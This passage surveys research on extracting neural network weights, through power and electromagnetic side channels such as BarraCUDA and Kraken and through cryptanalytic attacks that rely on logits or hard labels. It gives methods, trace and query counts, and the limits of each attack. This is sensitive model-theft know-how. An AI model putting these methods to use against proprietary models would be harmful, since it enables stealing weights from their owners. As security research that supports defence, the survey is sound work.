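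On the newer computer, which used 8-bit integers, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer with up to 3 million traces. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but this chip multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products in a single instruction. The register holds a sum that depends on all four weights, which gives 2<sup>32</sup> combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Their version of the first layer avoided this problem because it had only one input channel. In a separate test on a fully connected layer, they set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the sum. For deeper layers, they suggested using only the runs in which ReLU happens to produce the needed zeros, but did not test this.

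Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had an identical device for profiling. The weights were random rather than trained. Computing one 16-bit weight took six minutes, so a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. They considered a full extraction beyond their own means but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

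### Kraken and the signal across the room

Most large networks now run on Tensor Cores, parts of a GPU made for multiplying matrices. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked these units on the newer Jetson. In one step, they multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs. BarraCUDA had predicted the signal of a single calculation, which made the other 15 a source of noise. Kraken predicts all of them and adds up the bits that change:

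$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{16}\text{HD}(s_i,\,s_i')$$

Here HD is the Hamming distance between a running sum s<sub>i</sub> and the sum s<sub>i</sub>′ that overwrites it. This reduced the average number of traces from millions to between 100,000 and 300,000. A convolution also reuses each weight at other moments, and by combining three such moments, they found one weight after about 10,000 traces. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again with 8-bit integers and with inputs chosen so that only one weight counted at a time.

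In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to recover the weights of a language model from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small public model from Meta, on a desktop GPU and placed an antenna one metre away behind glass. The signal clearly revealed how many tokens (pieces of text) the model generated. To test whether it also revealed weights, they took the eighth weight in each of three attention matrices, assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven, and compared 5,106 candidates. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

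An attacker who doesn't know the first seven weights would also have to guess their combined contribution, a 32-bit number, and keep it fixed from run to run. That is difficult in a language model because an embedding layer turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, which the attacker can't choose freely. The experiment shows that information about the weights reaches the antenna, but Horvath and colleagues say the attack is not yet practical.

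They also point out that many secret models have fewer secret weights than their size suggests. Companies often adapt a public model with LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to an existing weight matrix. For a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights instead of 4.2 million. An attacker who recognises the public model only needs to recover the adapter. Kraken didn't recover an adapter, and even the one in this example has over 100 times as many weights as the layer it did recover.

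| Attack | What it recovered | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Guess My Weight | One 32-bit weight, exactly | Architecture, chosen input, same board for profiling |
| BarraCUDA, 16-bit | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Architecture, identical device, known random inputs |
| BarraCUDA, 8-bit | 316 weights in one layer | Architecture, identical device, one input channel |
| Kraken, close to the chip | 288 weights in one layer | Architecture, chosen inputs |
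| Kraken, from one metre | One of three tested weights ranked first | Architecture, the seven weights before each target |

### What happens with perfect measurements

None of these attacks went beyond the second layer of a convolutional network. Noise might be the obstacle, in which case better equipment would eventually remove it. Qaiss and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by simulating an attacker whose noise-free traces contained the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running sum. The attacker knew the architecture, and the networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Unlike most earlier researchers, Qaiss and colleagues attacked trained networks from the first layer to the last and carried every mistake forward into the next calculation. They left out the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers.

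For comparison, they simulated an attack on AES, the standard cipher, with a 16-byte key. The three networks classified small photographs, and the VGG-11 had far fewer weights than the version for large images.

| Target | Layers to recover | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 | Fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| Small CNN | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 for a working copy |
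| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

A working copy here is one that matches the original's accuracy on test images, which is 84.45% for the small CNN. Recovering the CNN's exact weights was much harder, and several layers still had errors even with 150,000 traces.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. Making an approximate copy of VGG-11's second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expected that further layers would not require more traces, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The 2026 study, which shares three researchers with that paper, found the opposite. The ResNet-18 attack failed at the second-to-last layer after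 about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than 5,000 US dollars to rent.

### Neighbouring weights that give the same sum

Ciphers are designed so that a small change in the key changes the result drastically, but two neighbouring weights in a neural network give nearly the same product, and rounding often removes the difference. A 16-bit floating-point number has only 10 bits for its fraction, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size, from about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1 to about 0.0078 between 8 and 16.

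The candidate weights 0.5 and 0.50049 are neighbours in this format. If the input is 1 and the running sum is 0.25, the new sums are 0.75 and 0.75049, and the chip stores two different numbers. If the running sum is 8, the exact results are 8.5 and 8.50049, but the chip stores 8.5 for both, so no measurement can distinguish the candidates in that run.

Qaiss and colleagues measured how often such collisions occur. For the first weight in a kernel, the closest candidate gave the same sum for about 25% of inputs, because multiplication also rounds. This rose to about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for weights late in a long kernel, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products. An attacker needs at least one input that separates the two candidates, so more traces help, but the last errors disappear slowly. Even when the sums differ, they may have the same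 Hamming weight. The Hamming distance separated candidates more often, and using it cut the number of traces needed for a working copy of the small CNN from 20,000 to 5,000.

### Less variety in deeper layers

CPA also requires inputs that vary. If an input to a deep layer is zero in every run, the weight it multiplies never affects the running sum. Many inputs to the deeper layers take only a few different values, because a classifier has to turn thousands of different cat pictures into the same answer.

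Tests on random networks understated how far the attack can get into a trained one. When Qaiss and colleagues filled the small CNN with random weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the values grew too large for the 16-bit format. With the usual random starting weights, they shrank towards zero. In both cases recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer on, while the attack went much further into the trained network. The earlier weights in a deep network determine how much the later inputs vary, so the distribution of the weights can affect CPA. Brosch and colleagues had concluded that it makes no difference, which may hold for the single layer they tested, whose inputs the attacker supplies.

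The choice of inputs also affects the number of errors. Earlier attacks mostly fed the network random numbers, but in the trained CNN these gave more errors than natural pictures in almost every layer, and the gap widened with depth. In the later layers, pictures that the network classified well also worked better than pictures it usually got wrong. This is probably because familiar images activate a wider variety of neurons. An attacker therefore benefits from having data similar to what the network was trained for, even though CPA doesn't require it.

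Convolutional layers allow a further remedy, because they use each weight at many positions in the image. At one position the input to a given weight may nearly always be zero, while at another it varies widely. Earlier attacks measured the same position for every weight. Qaiss and colleagues instead calculated the inputs at all positions and chose, for each weight, the position where the input took the most distinct values. They call this an adaptive receptive field, a receptive field being the part of the input that a kernel covers at one position. With 40,000 traces of VGG-11, the fixed-position attack failed, while the adaptive version produced a copy that matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

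Each weight in a fully connected layer has only one input, so if that input is always zero, there is no other input from which to recover the weight. Many weights in the second-to-last layer of VGG-11 remained wrong for this reason. The copy still worked because these weights have no effect on the output.

### Weights with the wrong sign

In floating-point format, a positive number and its negative differ in a single bit. After a ReLU, all the inputs to the next layer are zero or positive, so reversing the sign of a kernel's first weight reverses the sign of every non-zero product. This shifts each of those products' Hamming weights by one, and a constant shift does not affect correlation. Reversing the signs of all the kernel's weights also reverses the signs of consecutive running sums, so the Hamming distance between them stays the same. Zero inputs make a tiny difference, but the two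 versions still correlate at more than 0.998, which is too close to separate once there is any noise.

In the small CNN, this problem only affected the last layer, because batch normalisation made some inputs to the other layers negative. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the sign of one of the last layer's ten kernels, so the copy consistently misclassified the corresponding class and its accuracy dropped sharply. A few labelled pictures of each class are enough to detect and correct this error. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 apply normalisation before the ReLU, so the problem affects all their deeper layers. For these networks, Qaiss and colleagues used the next layer to check each kernel's sign. A kernel with the wrong sign gives that layer wrong inputs, which noticeably lowers the correlations for the weights that use them.

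### Why an approximate copy still works

A copy with many small errors can still be useful, despite the snowball effect. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and followed the running sum, more than 80% of the sums matched the originals again within a few steps, because rounding had removed the difference. ReLU also removes errors, since it turns a slightly wrong negative number into the same zero as the right one. Convolutions and pooling spread errors, because each output depends on several inputs, but not enough to ruin the copy.

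The rounding that hides a weight's last digits from the attacker also limits their effect on the network's output. If two candidate values for a weight give the same sums on thousands of natural images, the network will usually give the same answer with either. Errors can still build up from layer to layer when a recovered weight has the wrong sign or exponent, or when the attack fails to recover a whole layer.

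The approximate copies were also good enough to help an attacker prepare attacks on the original. Adversarial examples made on a copy of the small CNN recovered from 5,000 traces fooled the original about as often as examples made on the original itself. But these tests used ordinary images and slightly altered versions of them, so they don't show that the copy and the original agree on every kind of input.

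### Putting the noise back

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces, measured in units of one bit, so a 16-bit sum can contribute at most 16 units. The attack on the small CNN needed about 200,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 4, and about 400,000 when it was 8. At 16, even 800,000 traces were not enough with a fixed receptive field.

To find a realistic noise level, they simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and adjusted the noise until the results matched, at a standard deviation of 850. With random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack found 85.76% of the first layer's weights and 76.39% of the second's. As in BarraCUDA, they gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights so that a mistake could not affect the next guess.

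They then replaced the random weights with those of a trained EfficientNet-B0, used natural images and let mistakes carry forward. With the same noise and number of traces, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.74% (5 of 288) of the second layer's.

A rough calculation shows why an attacker with 12.24 million traces can find a weight's approximate value but not its exact one. The Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2, so with noise of 850 the correct candidate's correlation is only about 2/850, or 0.0024. Chance alone produces correlations of around 0.0003 over that many traces, so the correct weight stands out clearly, but so do its neighbours. If a neighbour's predictions correlate with the correct ones at 0.99, its own correlation with the measurements is only 0.00002 lower, which is less than the chance variation in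 that difference, about 0.00004.

The estimate of 850 is indirect and comes from one experiment. Qaiss and colleagues did not include Kraken's method in their simulation, which extracts more information from each trace by adding up many calculations with the same weight. They still doubt that better measurements and more traces will be enough for a full recovery, because attacks on the whole network would fail even at noise levels well below their estimate. Instead of recovering weights through CPA, other researchers have measured only whether each ReLU is active and computed the weights from queries.

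### Using the layers that can be recovered

An attacker can still use a partial result. In the layer where recovery fails, the best candidate no longer stands out clearly from the rest, so the attacker can tell which layers are reliable. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, replaced the others with random weights and trained the network on labelled images. For all three networks, the more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made on these partly recovered networks also fooled the original more often than examples made on a network trained from scratch. However, they recovered the first layers from noise-free traces, and an attacker working with realistic noise may not be able to recover even those layers.

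All these results apply to 16-bit floating-point networks. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that networks with integer weights, which small devices often use to save memory, may be easier to attack, though they did not test any. Integer addition doesn't round if the register is large enough, so neighbouring weights always give different sums when the input isn't zero. Changing the sign of a small number in the usual integer format also flips most of its bits, rather than just one as in floating point. And an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, which Joud and colleagues expected to simplify the attack. However, the lack of variety in deep layers would remain. On the chips that BarraCUDA and Kraken attacked, the hardware also added several integer products before storing the result, so the attacker had to choose the inputs or guess four weights at once.

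## How can weights be computed from a network's answers?

A ReLU network with any number of layers is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the slope of its output in any given direction is constant. At a critical point, one neuron switches and the slope changes abruptly. An attacker who sees only the network's answers can measure these slopes, and each change in slope depends on the weights of a single neuron.

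Carlini and colleagues built their 2020 attack on this property. They took the idea from differential cryptanalysis, in which code-breakers compare a cipher's outputs for slightly different inputs. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and can get the exact logits for any numbers sent as input, including ones that look nothing like an image.

### Finding one neuron

The fully connected part of the twelve-parameter network can serve as a network of its own, with inputs x and y. Neuron A has weights (2, −1) and bias 1, neuron B has weights (1, 1) and bias −2, and the output is

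$$f(x,y)=3\,\text{ReLU}(2x-y+1)-\text{ReLU}(x+y-2)$$

The attacker sets x to 0 and increases y. The output is 3 at y = 0 and 1.5 at y = 0.5, so it falls by 3 per unit. At y = 1.5 and y = 1.75 it is 0, so it has stopped falling. The two lines, 3 − 3y and 0, meet at y = 1, which makes (0, 1) a critical point. The attacker then checks that the output there is 0, because it would usually be different if two neurons had switched between y = 0.5 and y = 1.5. A similar search with x = 1 finds (1, 3).

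Neuron A's weighted sum is zero at both points. If its weights are a and b and its bias is c, then

$$0a+1b+c=0,\qquad 1a+3b+c=0$$

The first equation gives c = −b and the second gives a = −2b. The equations don't determine the overall scale, so the attacker can choose a = 1, which gives b = −1/2 and c = 1/2. These are the true values divided by 2. The pair (1, −1/2) is the neuron's signature, meaning its weights up to a common factor, and 1/2 is its bias on the same scale. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the critical line becomes a hyperplane, and the attacker needs 784 points on it.

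This calculation only works if both points belong to the same neuron, and the same searches also find B's critical points at (0, 2) and (1, 1). Carlini and colleagues therefore get the signature from a single critical point x*. They take a small step of size ε in some direction Δ, take the same step backwards, and compare the outputs:

$$f(x^*+\varepsilon\Delta)+f(x^*-\varepsilon\Delta)-2f(x^*)=\varepsilon\,c\,|w\cdot\Delta|$$

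Here w is the weights of the neuron that switches, and c is its effect on the output. The other neurons' contributions cancel because they are linear around x*. At (0, 1), dividing the result by ε gives 6 for a step in x and 3 for a step in y, so the first weight is twice as large as the second in magnitude. A step of the same size in both x and y gives 6 − 3 = 3 rather than 6 + 3 = 9, so the two weights have opposite signs. The signature is again (1, −1/2). Critical points with the same signature very probably belong to the same neuron.

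### Which side is active?

The sign of the common factor does not affect the critical line, but the wrong sign would make the neuron active on the wrong side. The attacker can determine the sign for neuron A with two queries. The output rises from 0 at (0, 1) to 1.5 at (0.2, 0.9), but remains 0 at (−0.2, 1.1). B is inactive at all three points, so A must be active on the side containing (0.2, 0.9).

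In a larger network, many other neurons are active near the critical point, so the output changes on both sides of it. Carlini and colleagues looked for steps that change one neuron's sum without changing the sums of the others in its layer. Such steps generally exist only if the network is contractive, meaning no layer has more neurons than the one before. Most networks of practical interest are not contractive, so the attack has to try every combination of signs in a layer, about 4 billion for 32 neurons and 10<sup>77</sup> for 256.

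### Peeling off the layers

Neurons in deeper layers also change the slope, and a critical point alone does not identify the layer it comes from. Suppose a neuron C in a second layer computes 3A − B − 3 from the outputs of A and B. While B is inactive, C's critical points lie on the line y = 2x. B switches on at (2/3, 4/3), and beyond that point they lie on 4y = 5x + 2. C's critical line therefore bends where it meets B's. The signatures measured on its two parts differ, while A and B each have the same signature everywhere. Carlini and colleagues collected many critical points and assigned the signatures that kept recurring to the first layer.

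Once the attacker knows A and B, they can calculate both outputs for any input and attack the second layer as they did the first, with these outputs as its inputs. Plotted by these outputs, C's critical points lie on a straight line again, 3A − B = 3. At the critical points (0.5, 1) and (2, 3), A and B output (1, 0) and (2, 3). Solving the same kind of equations as before gives C the signature (1, −1/3) and the bias −1.

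When a neuron outputs zero, the attacker can't measure the weight that multiplies its output. At (0.5, 1), for example, B is inactive, so measurements around this point don't reveal C's weight for B. On average, about half of a layer's neurons are inactive at any point, so the signatures have gaps. If one critical point gives (2, −1, 0, 4, 0) and another gives (6, −3, 0, 0, 9), the entries that are nonzero in both differ by the same factor, 3. The attacker can divide the second signature by 3 and merge the two into (2, −1, 0, 4, 3), then look for more points to fill the remaining gap.

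The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations, and can reuse earlier queries. In the small network, the extracted version of A outputs half as much as the original. At (0, 1.5), both neurons and the network output 0, so the output bias is 0. At (0, 0), the extracted A outputs 0.5, B outputs 0 and the network outputs 3, so A's outgoing weight must be 3 / 0.5 = 6. This is twice the original weight of 3, which makes up for the extracted A's smaller output.

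With this method, Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. The extraction took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the largest error in any weight was around one billionth. Their deeper networks were much smaller. The deepest had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and 1,110 parameters.

### Signs without trying every combination

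The running time of an exponential search doubles with every extra neuron, whereas that of a polynomial method grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab et al., 2023) introduces a polynomial method for finding the signs, called the neuron wiggle. At one of the neuron's critical points, the attacker makes a small change to the layer's input in the direction of the neuron's own weights. This changes the neuron's sum as much as a change of that size can, and the attacker doesn't need to know the sign to make it. The output should move a lot on the neuron's active side, while on the other side the ReLU blocks the neuron's contribution. Other neurons still interfere, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points and takes a majority vote.

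They tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, and found the signs of all but ten neurons. But they assumed that the attacker already had the signatures, and nobody had shown that signatures could be recovered so deep in a network. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), recovering the signatures was the real obstacle. When Foerster and colleagues combined signature and sign recovery in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, they could not get past the third layer of a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours they had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer, even though they assumed perfect knowledge of the first three.

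### Past the third layer

Liu and colleagues found two reasons for the failure, one of which is a bottleneck in earlier layers. If only two neurons in the first layer are active, all later layers depend on only two numbers. Three active neurons in the second layer then cannot vary independently, and many sets of weights fit the measurements equally well. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution. Liu and colleagues kept all the possible solutions from each point and looked for weights that the solutions from two points had in common, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

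The other reason is that deeper neurons can be mistaken for neurons of the layer under attack. Signatures from the wrong layer match if the same neurons in the intervening layers are active at both points, although Carlini and colleagues had expected them to differ. Liu and colleagues therefore followed each critical hyperplane outwards and discarded it if it bent where no known neuron could have caused the bend.

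For the signs, they combined the wiggle with a second method from Canales-Martínez and colleagues, which solves for all the signs in a layer together but usually has too few independent equations. They made up for the shortage by using the signs that the wiggle had determined with confidence. In their test on the network with 1.2 million parameters, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong and the combination got none wrong. They again assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier layers.

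They then ran the whole attack without such help on three networks with eight hidden layers each. It got through every layer of the two networks with eight neurons per layer. Attacking the larger of these, which was trained on CIFAR-10, took more than 900 million queries and about 19 and a half hours. In the third network, with 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures and recovered those imprecisely.

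The share of recovered weights overstates the attack's success. For the CIFAR-10 network, the attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output. However, about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, because each of its eight neurons has 3,072 inputs, and the first layer is the easiest to extract. Liu and colleagues also found that, for 73% of inputs, the attack had recovered every weight that mattered. For 74% of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's.

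### When the answer is only a label

Few services return their logits. When a service returns only hard labels, the attacker can see when the label changes but not when the input crosses a critical point. The inputs where the label changes form the decision boundary between two classes.

Suppose the small network calculates 3A − B − 3 and answers yes if the result is positive and no otherwise. Its decision boundary is the same bent line as for neuron C. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an input that gets a yes and one that gets a no. The attacker then follows the boundary and sees it change direction at (2/3, 4/3). This bend lies on B's critical line, so the attacker has found a critical point from yes-or-no answers alone. A point that lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's critical hyperplane is called a dual point.

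With more than two inputs, the boundary has two flat pieces that meet at the bend, and the attacker measures the direction perpendicular to each. For a neuron in the first layer, some combination of these two directions is proportional to its weights. The attacker can't tell from the labels which combination it is, so one dual point only restricts the signature to a plane. A second dual point of the same neuron generally gives another plane, and the signature lies where the two intersect.

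Neuron A never switches between on and off along this boundary. Where A outputs zero, the result is −3 or less, so the answer is always no. Removing A's ReLU would not change any label, so no hard-label attack can find A's critical line.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first attack on deep ReLU networks that uses only hard labels. For a network with n neurons in k hidden layers, the amount of computation is of the order of

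$$n\cdot 2^{\,n^2+n+k}$$

This number is about 17 million for four neurons in two layers, and about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> for ten. The deep test networks had no more than four neurons, and the attack could handle only two classes.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues replaced this search with an analysis of dual points. To find a neuron's sign, they walk along the decision boundary away from a dual point, once on each side of the neuron's hyperplane. The walk on the active side tends to reach the next bend caused by a later neuron sooner, because the neuron influences the later layers there. They reported extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They acknowledged that the attack would miss a neuron that doesn't affect the shape of the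 decision boundary, but thought this unlikely in a normally trained network.

However, this was not a full attack from the outside. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the sign recovery started from dual points and boundary directions determined in advance. It then took about 8.5 hours on a server with 256 processor cores. The walk also relied on access to the network's internals, since the program calculated the boundary's directions from the weights and directly detected when a neuron switched.

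### Neurons that almost never switch

An attacker can't find a critical point of a neuron that never switches between active and inactive. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, examined trained networks with high accuracy and found that some neurons didn't switch even after a very large number of queries. The number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch grew exponentially with depth. The claim that extraction takes polynomial time depends on the attacker being able to find dual points for every neuron with reasonable effort, which wasn't possible in these networks.

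The attacker can ignore neurons that are always inactive, because they contribute nothing to the output. But without the weights of an always-active neuron, the attacker can't calculate the inputs to the next layer. Ito and colleagues showed that leaving out even one such neuron causes errors large enough to stop the attack.

In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, two of the eight neurons in the fifth layer and two in the eighth layer never switched between active and inactive in the region they searched. Earlier researchers had thought always-active neurons were a minor problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their network, and Carlini and colleagues called them rare.

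Ito and colleagues' solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that an always-active neuron just outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The next layer behaves as if it received that sum directly from the layer before, so the attacker can recover the combined effect from the next layer's dual points. The copy is correct whenever the neuron is active, which is nearly always. This answers the objection for an attacker who wants a working copy, but it does not recover the neuron's own threshold, and doing so may still take an exponential number of queries.

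*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), published a year later by the same researchers, combines this technique with a new way to find the signs. The new method compares the direction of a neuron's weights, as seen from the input, with the direction of the decision boundary on each side of a dual point. The angle between them varies more from one dual point to the next on the side where the neuron is active, because there the neuron helps to shape the boundary. The comparison requires no new queries. With 50 dual points per neuron, where the walking method needs hundreds, it found 506 of 510 signs in a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

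Ito and colleagues then extracted trained networks using only labels, which they describe as a first for deep networks. (Carlini and colleagues had by then added a complete demonstration to their own paper, but on a network with constructed weights.) The trained networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and learned from handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this is weak evidence of how often they agree on real images, which occupy a tiny part of the input space.

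### Convolutions, memory and other activation functions

A convolution is a type of fully connected layer, so the same mathematics applies. Its repeated weights make the attack easier because an attacker can pool the critical points from every position of a kernel. Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, grouped dual points by kernel in this way, which made the attack up to about 600 times faster. They recovered the digit classifier LeNet-5 from hard labels, and the worst relative error in their experiments was about 0.000005. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also used only labels. They reported copies of digit and CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers that agreed with the originals on every test prediction.

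Both attacks cover average pooling, which is linear. With max pooling, which the twelve-parameter network uses, the slope also changes whenever a different value becomes the largest. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends the hard-label attack to a LeNet-5 with max pooling. It also speeds up the extraction by several orders of magnitude by replacing the slowest part of Carlini and colleagues' method, sorting dual points by neuron, with faster tests.

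Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, feeding part of each result into the next step and using the same weights throughout. Treating every step as a layer would make the network too deep to recover when the sequence is long. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, chose inputs for which the network behaves like an ordinary feedforward network whose depth depends only on the number of recurrent layers. The recovered weights can be ordered or scaled differently for the old state and the new one, so the attacker has to align them before reusing them at every step. The researchers extracted five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, both from logits and from hard labels.

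Carlini and colleagues had identified piecewise linearity as the only assumption essential to their attack. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, have since developed attacks for several other activation functions, including ELU, which is straight for positive values but curved for negative ones.

Some alternatives to ReLU make the attacker's work easier. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, so an inactive neuron no longer hides the weights behind it. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack recovered between 51 and 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a Leaky ReLU network, and none in the ReLU version. The attacker in these tests had access to the network's internal values, so the results show how the two functions differ but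 not what an outsider could do.

### The largest network extracted from start to finish

Most of the large figures in this literature come from experiments in which the attacker already had part of the solution.

| Attack | Answers | Hidden layers | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Logits | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | Queries only |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Logits | 8 of 256 | 1.25 million | Signatures known, signs recovered |
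| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | Hard labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | Dual points and boundary directions known for the signs |
| Liu and colleagues | Logits | 8 of 8 | 25,178 | Queries only |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Hard labels | 6 of 16 | About 14,000 | Queries only |

The largest fully connected network extracted from queries alone, measured by number of parameters, still appears to be the one from 2020, which has a single hidden layer. The deepest has eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. LeNet-5 in its usual form falls between the two, with about 60,000 parameters. VGG-11 has 132 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as any of them. All of these attackers knew the architecture.

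### Rounding errors

Carlini and colleagues' basic method found first-layer weights to within about 0.000001. The next layer's equations depend on these weights, and the error there grew to about 0.0001, which made the third layer unrecoverable. They therefore corrected each layer before moving on. They used the imprecise weights to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, searched for the true ones nearby, and solved the equations again with the corrected points. This roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Even so, Liu and colleagues named rounding as the main obstacle to extending their complete attack to deeper layers.

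Most of these experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, while deployed networks often use 32 or 16 bits. The difference matters because the attacker subtracts outputs that are almost equal. If two points are a distance h apart and each output has an error of up to η, the error in the slope can be as large as

$$\frac{2\eta}{h}$$

For outputs just above 1, η is about 10<sup>−16</sup> with 64 bits, 0.00000006 with 32 bits and 0.0005 with 16 bits. If the points are 0.001 apart, the slope can be wrong by 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, 0.0001 or 1, respectively. With 16 bits, the error may be larger than the slope. Rounding inside the network adds to these errors.

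Qaiss and colleagues also object that the attacks mostly target small or contractive networks, while the convolutional networks they studied get wider. The 2026 attacks on convolutional networks weaken this objection, but LeNet-5 is still far smaller than the VGG-11 and ResNet-18 that Qaiss and colleagues had in mind. Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on unknown architectures cites a separate study of the precision problem, *Finite-Precision Error Analysis of Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, by Xu, Zhang and Wang.

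A network with several outputs gives the attacker a way to reduce the error. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change at once, each by a multiple of the same weights. Let J<sub>1</sub> and J<sub>2</sub> be the tables of slopes on the two sides of the critical point, with one row per output and one column per input. For a neuron in the first layer, their difference is

$$J_1-J_2=c\,w^{\top}$$

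where w contains the neuron's weights and c its effect on each output. Every row is a noisy copy of the same signature. Earlier attacks used a single row. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, combined all of them, which takes no extra queries because each answer already contains every output.

Abad and colleagues tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, in 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic. Using all the outputs made the recovered weights more accurate, most clearly at 32 bits. They also tried longer steps, which make h larger and the error smaller as long as no neuron switches. But the test for switching relies on the same rounded outputs, so at low precision it sometimes accepted steps that were too long, which could make the estimates worse. They improved only the measurement of signatures and did not attempt to extract a whole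 network at 16 bits.

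## Can the architecture be worked out from the answers as well?

A customer who can only send queries has no trace from which to read the architecture. If two different architectures could compute exactly the same function, the customer could not tell from any set of answers which one the network has. In the early 1990s, mathematicians began to ask when two architectures can compute the same function.

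### What perfect knowledge of the answers determines

Sussmann and, separately, Albertini and Sontag solved the problem for networks with one hidden layer. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) extended the result to any number of layers. The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation function is tanh(x/2). If two of these networks meet certain conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same widths and the same weights, except that neurons may be reordered within a hidden layer and the signs of a hidden neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights may be reversed. Reversing these signs doesn't change the output because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

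Fefferman and Markel list the conditions and outline the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron may not be a fraction with a small denominator. Such conditions exclude cases such as two identical neurons, whose outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum. Almost any randomly chosen set of weights and biases satisfies the conditions.

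The proof treats the input as a complex number. The function tanh(x/2) becomes infinite at πi, 3πi, 5πi and so on, and at the corresponding negative values. A first-layer neuron with one input t, weight w and bias b is therefore infinite at

$$t=\frac{(2m+1)\pi i-b}{w},\qquad m=0,\pm1,\pm2,\dots$$

These points form an evenly spaced column in the complex plane, 2π/|w| apart and at horizontal position −b/w. For example, if the spacing is π and the position is −1/2, the weight and bias are either 2 and 1 or −2 and −1. The second layer adds infinitely many points that crowd around each of these, because the input to a second-layer neuron grows without limit near those points. A third layer adds points that crowd around the second layer's points. The number of levels of crowding gives the network's depth, and the number of separate sequences of points at each level gives the width of a layer.

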